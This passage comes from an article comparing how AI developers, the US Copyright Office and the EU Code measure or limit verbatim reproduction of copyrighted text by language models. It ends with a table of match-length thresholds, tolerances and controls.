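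The change fits the recommendation in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* to judge legal risk from outputs and match the tests to copyright law. The drawback is that what counts as "infringing" depends on the work and on national courts, not on a fixed length. A model could therefore pass a 50-token test and still infringe by reproducing a passage as short as the 15-word one in the GEMA case.

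The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, also relies on judgment. In the Office's view, a model's weights may themselves infringe if the model has memorized substantial protectable expression from a work. The Office considers a developer's fair use defense stronger if effective limits prevent the model from outputting protected material. Neither test sets a numerical threshold, and US courts would have to decide what counts as "substantial" or "effective".

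Regulators have good reason not to set a fixed match length, because any single length would be too long for lyrics and too short for standard contract clauses. But without a required test, outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard works. Regulators could avoid both problems by asking developers to publish their matching rule, the share of known copies it catches and the share of ordinary text it blocks.

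### The thresholds side by side

The table includes Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test for comparison because it is the only one that sets its threshold using text that was not in the model's training data.

| Rule | Unit | Length | Tolerance | Denominator | Controls | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and VaultGemma tests | Tokens | 50, after a 50-token prompt | None, or 10% edits | Sampled training passages | None described | Compare memorization across models |
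| Apertus test | Tokens | 500 | Average similarity, no cut-off | Inserted book passages | Unrelated books | Check a training method |
| AMALIA test | Words | No cut-off | None within a run | Sampled documents | The original model, as a baseline | Check what extra training added |
| Cooper and colleagues' test | Tokens | 50 | None | Sampled training passages | 5,000 later Wikipedia entries | Establish memorization |
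| Copilot filter | Characters | About 150 | Whitespace | Each suggestion | None described | Limit legal risk from public code |
| Claude Fable 5.1 instruction | None | None | Left to the model | Each answer | None | Avoid reproducing lyrics and prose |
| EU Code, Measure 1.4 | None | None | "In an infringing manner" | None | None | Prevent infringing output |
| Copyright Office report | None | None | "Substantial" expression | None | None | Advise on infringement and fair use |
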